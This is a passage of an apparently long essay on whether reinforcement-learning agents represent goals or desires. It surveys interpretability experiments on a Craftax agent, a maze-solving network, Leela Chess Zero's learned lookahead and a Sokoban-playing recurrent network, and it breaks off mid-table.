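An agent can pursue goals competently without having goal signals as easy to edit as those in the maze-solving networks. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find goal signals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game that rewards the player for gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps.

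Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted various candidate goals accurately, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. The agent receives the game as symbols, not as a picture, and the surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what a sensible player would do next. The probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that the network computed a goal internally. Using the probe directions as steering vectors also didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

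Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted the changed weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the fine-tuned copy. The researcher interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, similar to shards, and not as a general mechanism that could be aimed at any goal.

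The transplanted weights came from further training, so their success doesn't show that the original agent had a goal signal that could be redirected. The failed steering vectors don't rule one out either, because a signal could be non-linear or have backups elsewhere in the network. The agent plays the game well, but the premise that its policy contains a goal representation remains unsupported.

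## Whether a goal-location signal is a desire or a belief

Editing channel 55, which tracks the cheese, can send the mouse to a new place, but a false belief about where the cheese is would do the same. If a friend convinces you that your keys are in the kitchen, you walk there, but you want your keys as much as before. Channel 55 may likewise carry only the cheese's location, while something else in the network makes the mouse go there. In that case, channel 55 is more like a belief than a desire.

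### The objection and two replies

Mini and colleagues' first write-up of the project calls channel 55 part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader asked in the comments why the channel wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, an agent would most obviously revise its beliefs about the maze, and its desire for cheese can stay the same.

Grietzer replied that several channels track the cheese and that each seems to start a different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. Channel 42's patchy effect on steering is some evidence for this. There is also some evidence from integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output. With this method, the team found that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. These differences would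 be hard to explain if the channels merely supplied the cheese's position to a common store.

The channels may serve only the pursuit of cheese, which would make them less like an ordinary belief. The belief that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is useful both to someone who wants tea and to someone who wants to clean the fridge. But Grietzer also called each channel a "perceptual gate" to a pursuit, which seems to partly concede the objection. On that description, the channel detects the cheese and later layers produce the pursuit, and the team said it did not yet understand in any depth how those layers use the channels.

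In a second reply, the team defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so editing it edits the motivation. The team added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that don't look like motivation. That seems right, but the definition is so broad that it also makes my belief that there is beer in the fridge part of my desire for beer.

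The reader agreed that motivation reduces to simpler operations but gave a practical reason for distinguishing desires from beliefs. If an agent is clever and makes complicated plans, nobody could reliably choose a false belief that would make it pet all the cats in its environment. Editing its values might work, if it has values that researchers can edit. The team agreed but said it was more interested in how training forms motivations than in controlling agents this way.

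### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires and intentions by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire or intention is a reason to make the world fit it. Iwan Williams, who has written about whether language models have anything like intentions, gives an example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding the fridge empty, but someone who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and get some.

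Williams lists five typical features of intentions. They have a directive function, can concern the distant future, can be more or less abstract, involve commitment, and constrain further planning. Desires can be directive too, but they may conflict, as when someone wants both to eat cake and to lose weight, and an intention settles the conflict. If the mouse's attractions to the cheese and the corner are directive at all, they are more like desires than intentions because they can conflict.

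Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates the distinction with a list. If the list doesn't match the contents of a bag, the mistake is in the contents when the list is meant to direct what goes in, and in the list when it is meant as an inventory. The same words could serve either purpose, so you can't tell which kind of list it is just by reading it. Millikan also proposes that some representations are descriptive and directive at once, and Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, allows for the same possibility.

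Channel 55 might be both a description and an instruction. Its activation moves when the cheese moves, as a description should, and when researchers move the activation, the mouse often goes to the new place, as if following an instruction. But the two results suggest different contents. The description would be "the cheese is at this square", and the instruction would be "go to this square". If researchers activate the channel at an empty square, the description is false, but the instruction is still carried out if the mouse gets there.

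There is considerable support for the descriptive reading. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. One is accuracy, which requires that beliefs generally be true and that their truth help explain success. Channel 55 is usually active at the cheese's location, and when researchers activate it elsewhere, the mouse often misses the cheese.

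*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) proposes a test for the directive reading. A directive representation must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and fine changes in the representation must produce fine changes in the outcome. A honeybee's dance qualifies because it gets other bees to a particular location even though the flight they need varies with the wind. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is merely a trigger, because it can produce the contraction in only one way.

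Channel 55 seems to pass Ward's test, which is designed to separate directive representations from triggers. The same activation can move the mouse up when it is below the target or right when it is to the left, and shifting the activation shifts the destination. But a belief about the cheese's location would have the same effects in a mouse that wanted cheese, so passing the test doesn't rule out a belief.

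Ward also discusses a popular view that gives a different answer by treating a representation as a signal from a sender to a receiver. The signal is an instruction if the receiver always responds in the same way, and information if the response varies with the circumstances. The later layers of the mouse's network often respond to a cheese signal near the top-right corner but not to one far from it, so on this view channel 55 looks mostly descriptive.

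Whether a signal is a desire or a belief may sometimes depend on details that nobody has worked out. Ward's example is the markings on flowers that guide insects, which could mean "here is the pollen" or "land here". Which one they mean probably depends on facts such as whether the markings always accompany pollen and how different insects react to them. For channel 55, the corresponding facts are how the later layers use the signal.

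### Separating location from appetite

A toy mouse shows which edits could tell the two readings apart. It stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. Unit L is at 1 if the cheese is on the left and 0 otherwise, and unit R does the same for the right. The next layer treats negative activations as 0 and then computes

score = w × (R − L)

probability of going right = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

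L and R carry the location of the cheese. The weight w determines what the mouse does about it, with a positive weight producing approach and a negative one avoidance. The probabilities of going right are:

| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| w = +2 (approach) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| w = −2 (avoidance) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Suppose the mouse likes cheese (w = +2) and the cheese is on the left. Changing the location signal to "right" raises the probability of going right from 0.12 to 0.88, and so does changing w to −2. A researcher who saw only the change in behavior could not tell whether the location signal or w had changed.

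Trying the same edit with the cheese at the other end does help. These are the results for a mouse that starts with w at +2:

| Edit | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Hold the signal at "right" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Change w to −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Subtract the cheese vector for "right" | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Change w to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cheese vector here is the activations with cheese on the right minus those with no cheese, so L = 0 and R = 1. Subtracting it when the cheese is on the right gives the same activations as having no cheese. When the cheese is on the left, subtracting it only makes R negative, which has no effect on the next layer. Setting w to 0 makes the mouse indifferent to cheese at either end.

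The effect of editing a belief about location should depend on where the cheese is, while an edit to a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. This test can fail, because swapping units L and R in every scene gives 0.88 and 0.12, the same as reversing w. To separate those two edits, we would need a second behaviour that used the cheese's location but not its appeal. If the mouse also pointed at the cheese, swapping the units would make it point the wrong way, while reversing w would not affect the pointing. The real mouse only moves or stays put, so we can't make this comparison.

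The toy example also illustrates the reader's worry about control. If a mouse avoids cheese, falsely signalling "cheese on the right" sends it left, so anyone who wants to steer the mouse by planting a belief has to know its desire first.

It also shows how a network could approach cheese without any activation that represents wanting it. The weight w is the same in every scene, so swapping activations between scenes would never reveal it. If the real mouse's appetite for cheese is stored like this, it is still in the policy, which uses those weights whenever it acts. But the policy-only argument relies on representations of goals or value, and a weight that turns a location into a movement may not represent either.

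### Hidden cheese or unwanted cheese

Mini and colleagues' cheese vector lets us apply this to the real network. In the main text of their paper, they describe subtracting the vector as weakening the network's pursuit of cheese, but in an appendix they conclude that it probably stops the network from seeing cheese at a particular location. Grietzer had suggested this early in the project.

The best evidence for the appendix's reading is that the vector works only when the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. A vector computed in maze 0 (mazes are numbered by random seed) also made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, where the cheese was in the same place, but had no effect in maze 3. The two-square limit is not much more than the layer's grid spacing of about 1.6 squares (16 activations span 25 squares of maze).

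If the vector removed a general desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, as setting w to 0 would. Its failure to transfer is good evidence that it doesn't remove such a desire. It could still remove an instruction to go to one particular square, because that instruction would also be specific to one location.

The team also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse behaved the same way in both cases in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7, and the paper reports that a few mazes showed such a difference. The close matches are weaker evidence that subtracting the vector blinds the mouse to the cheese than they may seem. Cheese doesn't block the mouse's path, so a mouse that sees it but has no interest in it should take the same route as one that can't see it. In the toy example, the probability is 0.50 for both.

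The mismatches don't settle the question either. The vector was computed with the mouse on its starting square, so if the cheese's effect on the activations depends partly on where the mouse is, subtracting the vector when the mouse is on another square will remove too little of the cheese signal or too much.

Another reader of the write-up was fairly sure that the mouse stops seeing the cheese and proposed a test. Subtracting the cheese from the input image erases it from the picture. The reader expected the same subtraction to keep working in later layers for as long as the network is mainly decoding the image, and to stop working at the layer where the network has started to plan. Running the comparison at each layer would be informative, but a failure wouldn't necessarily mark the start of planning. It would show that the effect of the cheese had become mixed with other information, such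 as the positions of the walls, which can also happen in visual processing.

Grietzer's hypothesis would also explain why adding the cheese vector does nothing, if the mouse already sees the cheese perfectly well. But this explanation assumes that the later layers of the real network respond to the presence of cheese and ignore the strength of the signal. The toy doesn't work this way, since doubling R raises the probability of going right from 0.88 to 0.98. A desire with a maximum strength could also explain why the vector does nothing, so this result favours the belief reading only slightly.

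### Does the top-right vector escape the objection?

The top-right vector seems a better candidate for a desire, because adding it draws the mouse to that corner even when there is no cheese there. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. That would be close to strengthening a desire.

But the vector comes from opening a path to the corner, so it may encode only that such a path exists. Adding it in another maze could then make the network respond as if that maze had such a path too, which would attract the mouse as a real path does.

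The top-right vector's wider transfer between mazes doesn't rule out a belief either. Cheese can be almost anywhere, but the corner is in the same place in every maze of a given size, so information about its location should transfer among those mazes. A vector from a small maze also sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. If the vector had raised the corner's priority, it should have sent the mouse to the larger maze's corner instead.

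Both explanations wrongly predict that subtracting the vector would make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, either by lowering the corner's priority or by hiding a real path to it. The mouse's behavior near walls might distinguish them better. If adding the vector makes the network represent a path that isn't there, the mouse should sometimes push against the wall where the opening would be. If it raises the corner's priority, the mouse should go to the reachable square nearest the corner and stop.

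Whatever the vector does, beliefs alone can't easily explain why the mouse often goes to the corner when the picture plainly shows the cheese somewhere else. We could say it believes the corner brings reward, but that belief would move it only if it also wanted the reward. Something in the policy favours the corner, even if no activation represents the corner as a goal.

### Changing what the cheese is worth

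Experiments on animals suggest a more direct test. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes reward devaluation, in which an outcome stops being rewarding and researchers check whether the animal changes its behaviour. Its example is a rat in a maze whose water has moved. If the rat stops going to the old location after very little training, researchers take this as evidence that it has a goal and isn't just following a habit.

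That example won't separate belief from desire, because moving the water also changes what the rat should believe. We need a test that leaves the cheese where it is and changes only its value.

The existing mouse would fail such a test for the uninteresting reason that its weights no longer change, it has no memory, and it never observes its reward. If cheese subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, the mouse would fetch it exactly as before. Abel and Ho describe the ability to combine a goal with new knowledge about the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The mouse can use new information about where the cheese is and how long the path is, but it cannot learn that cheese now subtracts points.

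A fair test would need a network trained with a cue for the cheese's value. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 10 points when the maze has a white floor and loses 10 when the floor is grey, and the mouse learns to approach it on white and avoid it on grey. Researchers could then compare the cheese-tracking channels in two pictures that differ only in floor colour. The channels should be about the same in both if they carry only location, whereas an instruction to approach should weaken or disappear on the grey floor.

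Floor colour might alter the channels for reasons unrelated to worth, so activation patching would be a useful second step. Take the corridor again, with a grey floor and the cheese on the right. The mouse avoids the cheese, so it goes right with probability 0.12. Now overwrite the cheese-tracking activations with ones from a white-floor run, where the mouse approaches cheese. The probability of going right should depend on what those activations do:

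| Activations copied from | They carry only location | They carry "go here" | They have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White floor, cheese on the right | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| White floor, cheese on the left | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The two patches together distinguish all three possibilities, but neither does alone, because in each row two of the possibilities give the same result. A real network could still give intermediate results, for instance if the channels carried both location and some of the attraction.

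Mini and colleagues report no devaluation test on the maze network. Work on an agent that plays Heist comes a little closer to one, because a key in that game can stay in one place and become worth fetching as the agent progresses. When researchers set a region's activations to zero, the agent avoided that region, whichever item was there. This fits reading the activations as "go here" better than as "the key is here", but they could also describe which areas the agent has yet to deal with.

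*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a closer parallel in a language model, using a probe to track how much the model favoured different tasks. Telling the model that it hated cheese shifted its choices and the probe's scores together. A signal that only registered the topic of cheese should not have shifted this way, so the probe appears to have picked up something about the tasks' appeal. However, steering along the probe's direction changed the probability of a choice by only about 17 per cent on a set of borderline tasks.

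## Lookahead in a chess network

The mouse's network tracks cheese that is already in its input image, but a chess player often has to act on a position that hasn't arisen yet, because a move may be good only for what it makes possible two turns later. In some difficult positions, the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), one of the strongest chess programs, computes where one of its own later moves will land and uses the result to choose its current move. This lookahead is relevant to desire because wanting something usually involves taking steps towards it that aren't appealing in themselves.

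### The network and its training

Leela has two parts, a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, along with the chances that the player to move will win, draw or lose. The search program uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. Most of the experiments below leave out the search program, so the network must choose each move in a single pass. It still plays far better than most amateurs, and one version has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search.

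The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own set of activations, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular square, such as h4. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. The policy head scores each move using only the final activations at the piece's starting and destination squares. The value head, which is the critic here, estimates the result of the game. The policy and value heads share one trunk.

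Leela doesn't learn by PPO, as the mouse did. Its policy head learns to match the results of a search, in a procedure that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The program plays games against itself and runs a search before each move. At every position s in the search, it follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

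P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after it. Most of these evaluations come from the value head. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits and c is 1.5. A quiet move has a P of 0.60, 80 visits and a Q of 0.1, so it scores 0.21. A sacrifice has a P of only 0.05, but its 20 visits have led to excellent positions, giving it a Q of 0.9. It scores 0.94 and gets the next visit. If the sacrifice ends up with 900 of 1,000 visits, training pushes the policy head's probability for it towards 0.9. The value head learns to predict how the game ended. Value estimates therefore shape Leela's policy by guiding the search that the policy is trained to match, whereas PPO uses them to compute an advantage.

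A network trained this way could have memorised what searches tend to find or learned to do some of the looking ahead itself.

### Choosing the puzzles

To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, needed positions that rules of thumb would get wrong. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They count one turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

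- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave no more than 10 per cent to any of the first player's moves in the line.
- Leela gave at least 50 per cent to each of those moves.
- The smaller network gave at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply.

The first condition removes puzzles with obvious solutions. The other two ensure that there is one known, predictable line to look for inside Leela.

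Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. This selection is reasonable for testing whether Leela ever looks ahead, but the results don't show how often it does. In a post that shares the paper's title, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from choosing well in ordinary ones.

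### A knight sacrifice, step by step

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, which opens the file in front of Black's king. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Without the rook move, White has given away a knight.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find which squares held information that Leela's output depended on. They made a small change to the board that ruined the winning move but had little effect on the smaller network's output. In this puzzle, the change was at h6, between h4 and the king. They then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

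In early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two boards differ only there. In late layers, the most important square was g6, where the first move lands and where the policy head gets part of that move's score. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook will deliver mate, although nothing in the network's design makes that square special in this position.

Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 over all the puzzles. (Log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so this drop would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13.) For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37.

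Information at h4 can affect the knight move only if something carries it to g6. The twelfth attention head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other head. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A drop of 1.5 is large for a change to one number, but in most puzzles the drop was smaller.

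Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after it moves. In 78 of them, attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking information flowing out of the third move's landing square, in the heads that match the piece that would be there, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the matching heads at a random square, had little effect. This test used only lines longer than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out.

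The last piece of evidence is a probe that predicts where the third move will land. It compares the activations at each candidate square y with those at the first move's landing square:

P(third move lands on y) is proportional to exp[ (U h_y) · (V h_first) ]

Here h is the activations at a square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time on puzzles that weren't used to train it. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time. Guessing one of the 64 squares at random would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, so even a random network's activations carry some useful information about the board. The other 77 percentage points depend on what Leela learned.

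Nobody has shown that the activity the probe reads in Leela is the activity that moves the output. The probe is evidence of encoding and the patches are evidence of influence, but the only link between them is that both concern the same square. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a strict standard for language models. A single internal feature has to encode a later word, and suppressing it has to remove that word and change the words leading up to it. Jenner told Filan (2024), in the podcast episode *38.3*, that subtracting the probe's direction often damages Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations do about as much harm. The team also hasn't shown that adding a probe direction makes Leela choose a different move. Researchers could send the mouse to a square of their choosing, but with Leela they have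 mostly shown that play suffers when they destroy the information.

Jenner also told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur but are absent in some puzzles. They are generally much weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in the twelfth head matters less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

### Longer lines and rival moves

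*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeats and extends the analysis, focusing mainly on this dependence on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head matters much.

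For lines of five moves, patching the fifth move's landing square usually affected the network's choice of first move. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead, since a probe predicted its landing square poorly, though better than a probe on a random network did. The same head carried information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves when the squares formed the right pattern. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in lines that didn't.

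A probe can find some information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves has no significant direct effect when they differ from the squares of the player's own moves. A human who calculates the knight sacrifice has to check that Black must take the knight. Leela may do this in a distributed way that patching one square misses, or the replies in these puzzles may be so obvious that its choice of move depends little on them.

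Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line at a time, and Jenner reserves the word "search" for comparing several lines. Cruz found 609 puzzles with two good first moves where Leela chose each move about half the time. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other. We would expect this if each later move supports the first move of its own line and the two lines compete. The effects were smaller than with a single line.

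### Lookahead or a learned pattern

A reader of Jenner's post suggested that Leela might be recognizing a pattern instead of looking ahead. The reader argued that a strong player doesn't need to calculate the knight sacrifice, and said they would play it instantly in a fast game. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, the square next to the king is covered and a rook can reach the edge of the board. Further training would teach it that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network with this pattern would also need information about h4, so damaging that information would spoil its choice of move. The reader concluded that these methods can't distinguish lookahead from a pattern that spans several moves.

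Jenner replied that pattern matching and lookahead lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, for any king in a corner, or for any piece that gives mate after a sacrifice, and at some point the pattern is general enough to count as considering future moves. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. Cruz's results slightly favour this view, since one head does a similar job at different distances into the future, but Cruz concedes that the evidence can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

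The reader also proposed training a network both to choose moves and to report whether there is a forced mate, but leaving one tactic out of the mate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate. Jenner expected that a narrow enough omission would make no difference, and that even a broad one might not, because both outputs would use the same trunk. Passing the test would therefore not prove that the network looks ahead, although failing it would be evidence against lookahead.

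A further hint comes from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at whatever rating the user sets. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that raising the rating shifted influence over the move towards attention heads in later layers. If higher skill meant working through more moves, layer by layer, the shift should have been larger for longer mates. Relative to the best other move in the position, the shifts for mates in one, two and three were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers, too close to tell apart. However, Maia-3 was built for a different purpose from Leela, and a shift with skill doesn't measure how many moves a network considers.

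This distinction matters for desire because a player who only recognizes a pattern makes the knight move out of something like habit, however well the habit works, while a player who looks ahead makes it because they see that it leads to mate.

### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Even if Leela looks ahead, the result doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to read off a move at every layer, switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what was left to the policy head. Without its last layer, the network was rated 1670 in their tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network. Moves read from earlier layers were much weaker overall, but they were sometimes right when the final output was wrong.

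The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues except that Leela gets the first move wrong. Leela had to assign over 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct preceding moves, so it could finish the line once it was started. About 87 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead.

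Lookahead apparently did not fail in these positions. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe predicted it with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Zeroing the same single attention weight again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases.

An earlier layer could still have found some of these moves by luck, since most of the solutions are checks or captures, which the early and middle layers tend to rank highly anyway. The best evidence that lookahead mattered comes from puzzles where patching shows lookahead and the correct move is still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, removing the one attention weight meant the correct move no longer ranked first, so lookahead was decisive for a good share of the answers. In the rest, other parts of the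 network may have carried the same information, or the move may have ranked first without it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change in preferred move to learned caution. They used formulas from Stockfish, another chess program, to score how much each legal move changed quantities such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they then averaged these scores, weighted by the layer's move probabilities. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, and later ones gave more weight to safety. When the team steered the network away from reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that Leela had missed and failed 129 that Leela had solved.

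With the same steering, Leela also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in that set that every layer had got wrong. The steering must therefore do more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so a general push towards aggression would help with many of them. The result is good evidence that caution causes many of Leela's mistakes, but weaker evidence that caution specifically overrides lookahead.

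*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network rated a mate in one at 28.8 per cent, below another capture at 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the low rating to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one pawn.

The training search did not favour this caution in the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on them, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move. The network probably learned the caution in ordinary positions, where it is sensible, and carried it over to unusual ones where it is a mistake.

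In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move and giving the network the resulting board, where the win is one step closer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the network already rated the correct move higher when it was choosing.

### A winning line and a preference for winning

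White's knight move gives up a piece, and Leela's preference for it depends on information at the square where the rook will give mate. If that information concerns the rook move, as the probe suggests, then Leela favours the knight move because of where it leads, much as Haas's coffee drinker grinds the beans to get coffee. The evidence from the maze did not show this means-end structure.

We can't tell from this structure alone what the end is, or whether the network favours it. A twin of Leela trained to match a search for ways to lose would also have to detect the mate on h4, to avoid winning by accident, and a probe might predict the rook move just as well in the twin. Patching would distinguish the two networks, because removing this information makes Leela less likely to play the knight move and should make the twin more likely to play it. So the experiments show both that Leela represents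 a winning line and that the line counts in favour of its first move.

A later move could count in favour of the current one without the network representing winning as good. Filan raised the possibility that a network predicts what it will probably do later and prepares for it, without judging the later move desirable. Jenner answered that Leela represents specific moves, but that the team doesn't know what algorithm it uses. Leela might start from an attractive checkmate and work backwards, or it might judge each possible move by what could follow. The tendency to favour certain moves might also lie entirely in the weights, like the toy mouse's appetite for cheese. Jenner writes in his post that Leela could search without explicitly representing the objective of winning anywhere, and he thinks the network probably has no slot where one goal could be swapped for another.

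To find a preference for winning, we would look for a state that responds to a win however it comes about. Jenner told Filan about an informal test of this in a few positions with two routes to mate. Blocking one route left the network's evaluation high, but blocking both lowered it, as though either route were enough. The team never turned this into a systematic experiment, and the test measured the value head's output, so it doesn't show that the policy head uses such a state.

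A devaluation test would be harder to arrange for the network than for the mouse. The network's input describes the board, with details such as castling rights, but not the aim of the game, so researchers can't use it to signal that checkmate now loses. Jenner concedes that his team's results wouldn't show whether Leela is really trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning. In the forgotten puzzles, for example, something like safety prevails over a win that the network appears to have found. But the researchers computed safety from Leela's moves with Stockfish's formulas, and Leela could tend towards safe moves without representing safety as an end.

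The location of the lookahead also matters for the policy-only claim. The attention heads and landing squares belong to the trunk that the policy and value heads share, and Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their interventions and measured the value head's estimate of winning. Deleting the value head would leave the lookahead intact, but in the full network both heads use it.

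## Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The chess experiments showed that a later move can affect Leela's present one, but not how the network finds that later move. Researchers understand more about how a much smaller network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They can read its whole plan from its activations, and they have traced many of the weights that build the plan and discard the parts that fail. This makes it easier to investigate whether the network compares plans by how good they are, and whether anything in it represents the result the plans are meant to achieve.

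### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner usually stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these experiments have an 8 × 8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. Pushing a box onto a target earns 1 point, pushing one off loses 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Each step loses 0.01 points in the original experiments and 0.1 in some later ones.

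In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to plan without built-in search. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board. Each update to a square's memory depends on what is on the board, what the memory holds at that square and its neighbours, and a summary of the whole board. The same weights apply at every square. The standard version has three layers and runs all three three times per move. Each run is called a "tick", and the memory carries over from one move to the next. Nothing in the design generates possible moves or compares their results.

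After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels, while the next best network solved 96 per cent. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether the agent did better with more time to compute before acting. They held it still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave the network more ticks on the same board. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent.

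The agent also takes extra steps that give it time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of this work, describes the network as greedy by default. In levels that it solves only with the extra time, waiting makes it place the first three boxes much later but hardly changes when it places the fourth. Giving up a little reward for a better plan looks purposeful, though training could have reinforced the circling simply because it led to more solved levels.

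### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself by training linear probes. For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The basic probe uses only the 32 activations that one layer stores at that square.

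"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so the team used a score that gives the five answers equal weight. The probes scored far higher on the network's activations than on the raw board. Adding the surrounding squares to their input made little difference, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

Together, the answers form a map of arrows, most of which join into paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target. This would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and within a few ticks the arrows showed a longer route. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, although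 one of the boxes could reach no other target. The network then redirected the other box.

These examples come from levels that the team designed to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the network revises a plan. In a broader test of 1,000 episodes, the team held the agent still for five steps and compared the arrows at each of the 15 extra ticks with what the agent later did. The match improved over the ticks. During training, the arrows became accurate at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking.

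### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations at the squares along the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at one square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

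| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
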